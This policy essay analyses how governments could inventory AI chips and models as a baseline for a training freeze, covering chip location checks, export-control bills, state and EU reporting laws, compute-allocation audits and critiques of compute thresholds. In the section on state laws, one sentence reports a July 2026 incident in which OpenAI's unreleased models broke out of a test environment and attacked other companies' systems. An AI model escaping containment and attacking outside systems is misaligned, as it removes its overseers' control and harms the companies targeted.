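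The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia or Singapore but not in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

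A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The check can therefore catch a smuggler who claims that a chip in China is still in Malaysia. But real networks are slower than the theoretical minimum, so the check can also fail to confirm an honest owner's location. It identifies a region rather than a building, which is precise enough for export controls but not for a baseline that has to list sites.

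Chips already sold can be located this way only if they can prove their identity and connect to the server. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s, so at least some installed chips qualify without new hardware. The method can't locate chips that lack the identity feature or that their owners keep offline. If a chip doesn't respond, the authorities know only that they haven't located it.

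The obvious attack is to extract the secret key. An owner who did this could have an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the timing would look right. Baker and colleagues' review of chip security in general suggests that this attack should be taken seriously. They report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies, and that Nvidia's chips lack the separate security module that many of the experts they interviewed recommend. They also note that some other devices, such as iPhones, have become much harder to break into. The timing check will probably catch ordinary smugglers, but it would be rash to rely on it against a state with its own chip laboratories.

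### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

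In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor the inventory. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This would create a partial directory of exported chips. Because the act is meant to keep chips out of China, it would not list those in American data centres, and it would not cover chips that Chinese companies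 make themselves.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became harder to maintain on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software helps customers show American auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia had first offered the software as an optional service for monitoring power use, faults and overheating.

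A small program on each server sends data to a cloud service, and a separate Nvidia service checks cryptographic evidence from the chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays as well as server data to assess location. The cryptographic check doesn't cover all the chips that the software monitors. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a software vendor's page, it works on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100. The earlier demonstration on H100s suggests that this is a limit of the product rather than the chips, but for now the check leaves out much of the older stock.

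Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the company would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also promises to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, but has not said how it will enforce the new requirement or what penalties it will impose.

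Customers who want more chips may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software without much pressure. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would gladly install the software if it helped get orders approved. The same incentive could persuade honest owners to register their old chips so that they can buy new ones. It would not influence owners who already have all the chips they need or who bought them on the black market.

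### Do new chips make the old ones unimportant?

The case for focusing on new chips depends heavily on how fast the installed stock grows. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up 30% of the total after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. A register that covered only new chips would therefore include about nine-tenths of the stock within two years, even if no old chips wore out.

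The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't address MIRI's objection that making new chips doesn't reduce the number of old ones, which falls only as they wear out.

Whether the share or the absolute number of hidden chips matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Baker and colleagues think governments probably can't enforce a fixed computing limit indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification to watch the frontier, so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If the frontier keeps moving, a hidden stock of old chips falls further behind it, which supports the argument that growth makes the stock less important.

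A freeze stops the frontier from moving, so an old cluster that could break the ceiling on the first day can break it just as easily two years later, and better algorithms will have made it more dangerous. A freeze on new hardware would also stop the supply of training-capable chips from growing. Under a hardwired pause, with factories making only inference chips, virtually all the world's training-capable chips would be old ones for as long as they lasted.

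The argument from growth also leaves out how the old chips are distributed. If two million unregistered H100s were spread evenly among 20,000 owners, each owner would have 100 and would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A single government with all two million would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks. It is therefore reasonable to count known data centres first, provided the search for unknown ones concentrates on owners who could have assembled a large number of chips.

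### A freeze before the tools are ready

If reliable checks on what chips are doing are several years away, a freeze that began now would have to work without them. The crudest substitute is to switch the chips off. An inspector can confirm that a hall of servers has no power without seeing any secret code, and it no longer matters that most AI chips can do both training and inference. The disruption would be large, because customers who have nothing to do with training rely on the same chips.

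Proposals from the second half of 2026 would avoid a sudden shutdown. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for building the tools first, while the hardwired pause would leave old chips running until they were replaced. Fithian's argument implies that large sites could stay on, because somebody would notice a diversion on the scale needed for new training.

How safe it is to leave the data centres running depends on the ceiling on training compute. On 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take most of a year, long enough for employees to report it and intelligence agencies to notice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could finish within a single work shift. A state that insisted on the lower ceiling before the technical checks existed would have to switch the big clusters off, disconnect the fast links that training needs, or accept that it could not tell whether the other side was complying.

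## The case for building the inventory from company reports and existing law

Without waiting for a treaty or new sensors, a government can get a baseline by ordering the companies on its territory to report what they hold, as the United States briefly did. On this view, a few countries would start with reporting rules at home, outside auditors would check the reports, and an international inventory could grow out of the national ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likewise proposes starting with rules on how American companies use their computing, followed by an international arrangement if one proves feasible.

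The approach is attractive because it needs to cover only a few companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this concentration among the properties that make computing suitable for verification. In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed reporting thresholds. Sending questionnaires to 15 companies is much less work than searching a country for clusters of two dozen chips.

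Reports that begin well before a freeze are also harder to fake. A company that learns in May that a freeze starts in June can leave a hall of chips off its first declaration. But if it has filed figures every quarter for two years, an earlier filing probably includes those chips, and the company would have to explain where they went.

### The American order that covered clusters

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to an inventory than any other rule discussed here. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models above 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished parameters, how those parameters were protected, and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location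 and computing power.

The order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold works out as follows:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

MIRI's draft treaty covers clusters starting at 16 H100-equivalent chips. The American reporting threshold was about 6,300 times as high, so a company could own a very large data centre without having to report it.

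That comparison assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but the order didn't specify a precision. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 is twice as fast, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. Chip makers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", which assume that many of a model's parameters are zero and the chip can skip them. This doubles an H100's advertised speed again, so about 25,000 chips would be enough. A company and a regulator could both read the order honestly and still disagree by a factor of four about how many chips reach the threshold.

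In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule to carry out the order. The text in the Federal Register (2024) excluded sparsity but still did not specify a numerical precision, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s would be above the computing threshold in 8-bit arithmetic and below it in 16-bit. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, and the rule counted each such step as two operations, so companies could not halve their figures by counting it as one. The rule also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre.

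Companies would have reported by email. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had done a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau expected this to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one employee's time at each.

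The proposed rule had a serious gap as a tool for setting a baseline. It applied to companies that conducted a large training run or that were "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Read literally, it required no report from an owner whose 120,000-chip cluster had been running for a year and who planned no other. The order had also covered clusters that somebody already possessed. Commerce may have meant to cover them too. The introduction to the rule mentions companies that "have developed" large clusters, and in January 2024 the bureau had already sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as building large models. A baseline rule should avoid this ambiguity by requiring each owner to list everything it holds on a given date.

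The order also told Commerce to draft rules under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer that trained a large model on their machines, including the customer's identity. Providers would have to demand the same reports from foreign companies that resell their services. Having providers report is sensible because they know how many chips a customer rents even if the customer reports nothing. But if a developer and its cloud provider both report the same 200,000 chips, the government needs addresses or serial numbers to avoid counting them twice.

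President Trump's administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis of the proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of new models before release, and that it selects models by their ability to conduct cyber operations rather than by training compute. The analysis warns that there could be gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and it mentions no duty to report clusters.

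But Congress granted the legal power behind the 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to assess the industries that national defence depends on. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, a later president could order another survey without a new law, though any president could cancel it as quickly as Trump cancelled the first.

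### What the other laws would reveal

The table shows the main reporting rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What, and to whom | Is hardware covered? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; holders of clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Training plans, ownership of parameters, safety tests, sites and capacity of clusters; to the Commerce Department | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
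| Commerce's proposed rule | The same, with faster network links | Quarterly notices and answers to questions; to the Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes, but mainly new clusters | A proposal without its original legal basis |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of each such model; to the European Commission | No | In force, with a later deadline for older models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Safety plans and reports on new models; to the public. Serious incidents and summaries of internal risks; to the state's emergency office | No | In force since January 2026 |
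| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Safety plans; to the public. Serious incidents; to the state | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same companies | Safety plans, reports on new models and audit results; to the public and state officials | No | Signed; main duties start in January 2028 |
| EU energy reporting | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy use, power capacity and water use; to a European database | Only through its power | In force |
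| China's register of generative AI services | Public services that could influence opinion | The service and its provider; to the Cyberspace Administration | No | In force since August 2023 |

A government could not learn from any of the rules in force how many AI chips are in a particular building. It could learn more about models, but each rule serves its own purpose.

The EU has the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model passing it, or of learning that the model will. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total includes post-training and the production of artificial training data. However, providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the oldest models may be listed last, which is a drawback for a baseline. The act also applies only to models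 on the EU market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory may never be listed.

The three American state laws mainly cover safety practices. A regulator can infer from the filings that a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether it took twice or twenty times as much. The revenue test also exempts a rich start-up with a huge cluster but little revenue from the heavier duties. According to IFP, the law requires companies to disclose very little about how they divide their computing among different kinds of work. It adds that neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems.

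Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. The laws would be harder to enforce against a company with no office or bank account in the United States.

Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. Developers must publish a summary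 and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

These audits will check whether a developer complies with the act, not count its models. They come closest to an inventory when they cover the developer's safety plan, which must describe how it secures unreleased parameters against tampering or transfer, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor would naturally begin by asking which unreleased models exist. But the audits won't start before 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, has it taking effect a year earlier but also puts the reports and audits in 2028.

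The EU's energy rules are the most sensitive to hardware, though they aren't about AI. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the rules' reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts is enough to run roughly 390 H100s. That is 25 times MIRI's threshold, while the American order's is 6,300 times MIRI's. At 40% use, 390 chips would take about 74 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. But a bank's ordinary servers also draw power, and operators don't have to report which chips they use. The data could give inspectors a list of buildings to ask about, though it would omit data centres that work only for defence, which the rules exempt.

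China instead requires companies to pass a security review and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The regulator publishes the names of the registered services and their providers. The register has no compute threshold, so it includes small models that the public can use. It could omit the most powerful model in the country if the owner keeps that model private.

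### Thresholds as a filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends training compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Because a large run costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. The paper doesn't claim that training compute measures danger precisely, and it recommends that governments update any threshold regularly.

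Better algorithms weaken these thresholds, as they do MIRI's. The paper cites research finding that better algorithms improve models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would, so after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also exploit vague rules about what counts toward the compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats the choice of which activities to count as one of the main unsettled problems.

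### Disclosing how companies use their computing

The laws above do not cover how much computing each company has or how the company uses it. In November 2026 Lifland proposed filling this gap with verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety work and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

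Lifland wants auditors to check the stock of chips as well as their use, and points out that many rules that never mention computing depend on both checks. For example, a company might promise to wait three months before its own researchers use a new model. It could break that promise by running the model on hidden chips, or by labeling its researchers' work as a customer's. Lifland says he has "medium" confidence in the overall argument.

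A week later Larsen and Dean published the detailed design behind their cap on capabilities research. Each entry in the job log records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, the company also records the code, the data and whether an AI agent started the job. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results feed back into training. It also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to.

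How the hours are converted into H100-equivalents can decide whether a company complies. Suppose a company has 40,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s on one kind of work and 4 on another. The company uses 8,000 of the newer chips for research that makes models more capable.

| Value of a newer chip | Total (H100-equivalents) | Capabilities research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
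| 2.5 H100s | 140,000 | 20,000 | 14.3% |
| 4 H100s | 200,000 | 32,000 | 16% |

The company meets Larsen and Dean's suggested cap of 15% with the first conversion but exceeds it with the second. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios, though a government would do better to set the same ratios for everyone.

AI classifiers would do some of the sorting by purpose, and people would do the rest. Work counts as capabilities research if it helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They list misclassifying research among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to lie. A team under pressure to stay below the cap will find reasons to call its project safety research.

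The company also has to estimate its idle computing, which includes spare and broken machines and new racks not yet switched on. In the illustrative disclosure, this is 7% of the total. The category matters for a baseline because counting only busy chips would miss hardware that could start training the next day.

Companies might publish the results every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects classed as something other than capabilities research, which the company would select at random in proportion to their use of computing. If a tenth of the computing in that group really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though somebody would still have to recognise it from its description. If the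 share were 2%, the chance would be 45%.

A false report should carry serious consequences. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety plans that SB 53 requires and later move them into their financial reports, where executives face real liability. They expect chief executives would then investigate their own companies to avoid signing something untrue. This seems plausible, and a treaty inspector abroad doesn't have this advantage.

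Even so, they argue that the simple version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then by taking additional measures. They base this estimate on reasoning about possible attacks, and it hasn't been tested in a company. If it means that 6% of a company's computing could be hidden or miscategorized, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. An error of that size would be tolerable for a rule intended to slow research down, but it makes the system a poor basis for a limit on single training runs. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which at 40% use would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days, although they would need about 16 months for 10²⁷.

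The log also has gaps as a source for the baseline. It records chip types but not addresses or serial numbers, so inspectors would need a separate list of sites. It shows how much computing an unfinished training run has used since the log began, but not before. It includes only models in use, because a finished model stored on a disk consumes no GPU-hours. Companies would have to list their stored models separately.

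### The Institute for Progress's proposals

IFP's August 2026 plan shares some of this approach but does not call for compulsion where a baseline would most need it. The plan recommends that AI companies publish how they divide their computing between pretraining, post-training, other research and serving customers. It does not recommend a law requiring this, and would limit legal duties of public disclosure to information about risk management. IFP thinks the commercial sensitivity of the figures is manageable, so the main obstacle would be companies that prefer not to publish. A voluntary inventory will therefore be least complete for the companies with the most to hide.

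One of the federal bills it supports, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This would restore regular reporting to the government on unreleased models, which the 2025 revocation ended, but the bill as IFP describes it does not include a count of chips.

IFP's proposals on verification are more ambitious. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. It proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to fund research, provide test hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre. Providing test hardware matters because a single rack of current AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions.

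The consortium would also run a competition in which each team gets a small cluster, with less than a megawatt of power, and runs real AI work on it. The teams would sign mock agreements with each other and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The competition could produce an error rate measured while skilled people were trying to cheat, which the 6% estimate lacks.

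IFP believes that governments may be able to enforce limits on their own companies without any new technology, by threatening legal action. This is the strongest argument for starting with domestic companies, because courts, employees and suppliers' records all make it harder for them to lie. IFP also wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep tracking American chip sales. If sellers' records show 300,000 chips going to a company that declares 250,000, officials can ask about the other 50,000 before they visit any building.

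### What company reports leave out

Smaller owners are the most obvious omission. Under the American thresholds of 2023, a company with a cluster of 50,000 H100s would not have had to report its hardware if it measured speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% use, that cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours and 10²⁵ in six days, so it could train a new 10²⁵ FLOP model every week without reaching the 10²⁶ threshold for reporting models either. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to be reported, but it would take the cluster 19 months. These thresholds therefore suit a freeze with a high ceiling but would be nearly useless for MIRI's.

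A government could lower the threshold to 1,000 chips by changing a few words in a regulation. The forms would still cost little, but far more owners would have to file them, and some wouldn't. Officials would then have to look for the owners who hadn't reported, and collecting reports would start to turn into the search that MIRI describes.

Developers can also divide or alter their workloads so that no single one reaches the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines various forms of this tactic and derives a way to detect them from what a cloud provider could realistically observe. It concludes that detection is probably feasible and practical, but also discusses trends in AI workloads that could defeat the method. The method relies on a provider that monitors its customers. A company that trains on its own chips would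 have to report itself, unless an auditor had access to its logs.

Secret state projects are as hard to detect with this approach as under MIRI's plan. A government that collects reports can exempt its own laboratories, as the European energy rules already exempt defence. IFP accepts that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. It proposes that American intelligence agencies start looking for them now, using satellite images, infrared sensors, informants and records of the chip trade.

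Confidentiality creates a related problem. Commerce promised to keep its survey answers secret, which probably made companies more candid. But China can't rely on figures it isn't allowed to see. To make a national survey part of an international baseline, the United States would have to show China at least the sites and chip counts of its leading companies, which those companies would have reported in confidence. None of the laws in the table was drafted with a treaty partner in mind, but a new reporting law could state in advance which figures the government may share with one.

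## The case against attempting such an inventory

MIRI, Baker and colleagues, and IFP disagree about which hardware to count, but all assume that a count is worthwhile. Some critics think it would measure the wrong thing. Others worry about who would see the list and who would gain the power to search. The US administration rejects the freeze the list is meant to support. Most of these critics were writing about compute thresholds or a slowdown rather than a baseline, so their arguments need some adapting.

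### Training compute as a measure of danger

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic went into a model but does not measure the properties of the result. A compute threshold therefore treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one had safety training.

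Better data and methods can also replace computing power. Hooker's examples include Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B with 22 times fewer parameters. The parameter counts overstate the difference a little, because Meta trained the smaller model on about four times as much text, which makes the gap in training compute nearer five to one. A gap of that size is still a problem for any rule with a fixed compute ceiling.

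Training compute is an even less reliable measure of risk for specialised models. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one such model had already used six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk, and that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes that biological design tools can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. It cites a report that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's TPUs.

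Reasoning models, which spend extra computing on each answer, have strengthened the objection since Hooker wrote. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference per task

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute per task would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its training compute would still be within MIRI's limit. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point.

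An inventory would also have trouble accounting for distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distillation separates a model's abilities from the original training run. The smaller model's FLOP count leaves out most of the computing that gave the stronger model its abilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, and China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, a Chinese register of models would understate the computing behind some of them, even if every figure in it were true.

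Ordinary fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, which would fit under MIRI's separate cap on post-training.

### Is a first filter enough?

Defenders of thresholds answer that compute is only a first filter, and that regulators should test the models it catches. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call thresholds "one tool among many" and see capability tests as a supplement to them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Even Ansari (2026), who argues in *Beyond Training* that current rules wrongly ignore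 inference, would keep thresholds as a "useful pre-screen".

This reply works well for a reporting rule, where the owner of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. It works less well for a freeze, because training runs above the ceiling are illegal. No second test exempts a harmless run above it, and a dangerous run below it can escape scrutiny unless the rules also cover smaller runs, as MIRI's approval requirement does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses a partial remedy, a safety buffer. Current methods can improve a finished model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, so regulators could set the threshold for oversight correspondingly lower.

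The objection seriously weakens the case for listing each model's training compute, but it weakens the case for counting chips much less, because inference also runs on chips. Giving a model 10,000 times the computing per task takes roughly 10,000 times the chip-hours. If capability increasingly comes from inference, it matters more who owns the chips. However, Ord points out that developers can spread inference over many locations far more easily than training, so a list of the largest data centres would reveal less about who has the most capable systems.

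The critics' alternatives would not work as a baseline either. Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several risk measures. The index would be useful on a register, but the percentile would not, because it depends on new releases, which a freeze is supposed to stop.

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds may not last because developers want to cut their compute costs anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) later proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A list of companies is easy to draw up, but an inspector can't use it to determine whether a company's newest model existed before the freeze.

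Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 already have commercial technology to support them. But none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the most worrying kind of opponent for a treaty, so governing inference directly is not yet a ready option.

Another practical objection is that too many models will exceed the compute threshold for regulators to manage. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, and warns that such growth could strain regulators. This seems a minor worry for a baseline, because a register of 165 models is short and an effective freeze would stop it growing.

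On balance, the proxy argument is a good reason to record each model's test results, the models it learned from, and how much its performance improves with extra inference alongside its FLOP, rather than to record nothing.

### Secrets and targets

MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. A competitor who sees a list of an owner's chips and their connections can estimate how large a model the owner could train next. The existence of a large cluster at a military site may itself be secret.

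Arms control usually deals with the risk of leaks through managed access, which lets inspectors see what they need while the host hides the rest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. This works rather well for counting chips, because an inspector can count servers and check their identities without looking at a screen, but it works badly for reconstructing a training run, because inspectors would need the sensitive logs, code and data to establish how much compute the run used. The risk of leaks therefore depends heavily on how much the baseline tries to establish.

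States could also keep the list confidential at first. For every site, each state would write an entry, add a long random number, compute a digital fingerprint of the two together, and hand over only the fingerprint. If another state later asked about a particular building, the owner would reveal that entry and its random number, and inspectors would check that they produce the same fingerprint. The random number stops a rival from guessing addresses and testing them against the list. The fingerprints also stop the owner from later adding a building it left out or changing the number of chips it listed.

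Nobody can verify the national total until the state has opened many of the entries. The method also doesn't reveal a site that its owner left out, though it makes the omission harder to explain once someone finds the building.

Keeping entries confidential also helps ease the fear that an enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets. The biggest commercial data centres are already hard to hide, because they need huge buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and their owners often announce them. An enemy would learn most from the list about small and military sites, which are also the ones other states most want declared.

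The American and Soviet exchange of nuclear base locations, which Baker and colleagues cite as a precedent, is only partly reassuring. Each superpower could expect nuclear retaliation if it attacked the other's bases. An attacker might expect a much milder response to sabotaging a data centre, particularly if it used a cyberattack and denied responsibility.

MIRI's plan to consolidate chips makes this problem worse than an inventory alone would, because each site becomes a more valuable target. A state worried about this could agree to list its chips but refuse to move them.

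### Who would hold the power to search

A government that wants to find every cluster of two dozen GPUs needs access to sales records, the right to enter private premises, and informants. It could use the same powers against a newspaper, a political opponent or a start-up that competes with officials' allies. MIRI admits that its agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although it expects less than on the present course. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report that makes the case for governing chips, has a chapter on the risks of doing so and possible guardrails.

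The best protection is a high reporting threshold. Even MIRI's 16-chip rule exempts most private individuals, and a threshold of 10,000 chips would exempt nearly everyone. Requiring a court warrant for each search and keeping the register from the police would also help. But these safeguards slow the search, and a government intent on abusing its powers can ignore them. Under a strict freeze, a government can't search thoroughly for small clusters and still intrude as little as it would with a company questionnaire.

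Privacy is a weaker objection to an inventory than to some of the alternatives. Counting chips reveals nothing about what people ask a chatbot. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users much more than monitoring training runs, so the objection would become far more serious if officials responded to the inference problem by logging how everyone uses existing models.

Some critics expect companies rather than governments to abuse the rules. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", in which leading companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. He also suspected that the companies were worried about product liability, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He argued that companies that find their own models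 frightening can slow down without permission.

The capture argument has some force against a freeze. Suppose three companies own all the models above the ceiling on the date of the inventory. They could keep selling access to those models, but nobody else would be allowed to train a competitor. The inventory date would then determine which companies are in the market, and companies would have a strong incentive to finish one more model before it.

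The argument that regulation would entrench established AI companies is weak against an inventory alone. Filling in a form doesn't keep anyone out of the market, and the American reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have applied to very few companies anyway. Sacks suggested that companies slow down on their own, but Amodei pointed out that action by a single company isn't enough, because its competitors can carry on. Trump suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the same companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would entrench them.

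### Governments that do not want a freeze

The most direct objection is that there will be no freeze, so an inventory for one is a waste of money. In September 2026 Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the growth of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He described the race with China as one with no second place, and said he hadn't wanted to do anything about cooperating with Beijing "because we're leading". The Straits Times reports that he called AI companies' warnings "a hoax", and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips in question, has dismissed the risks as overblown.

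Other company heads have moved towards caution without endorsing a freeze. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to The Korea Times. A company can make that decision about its own models without a count of anyone else's chips.

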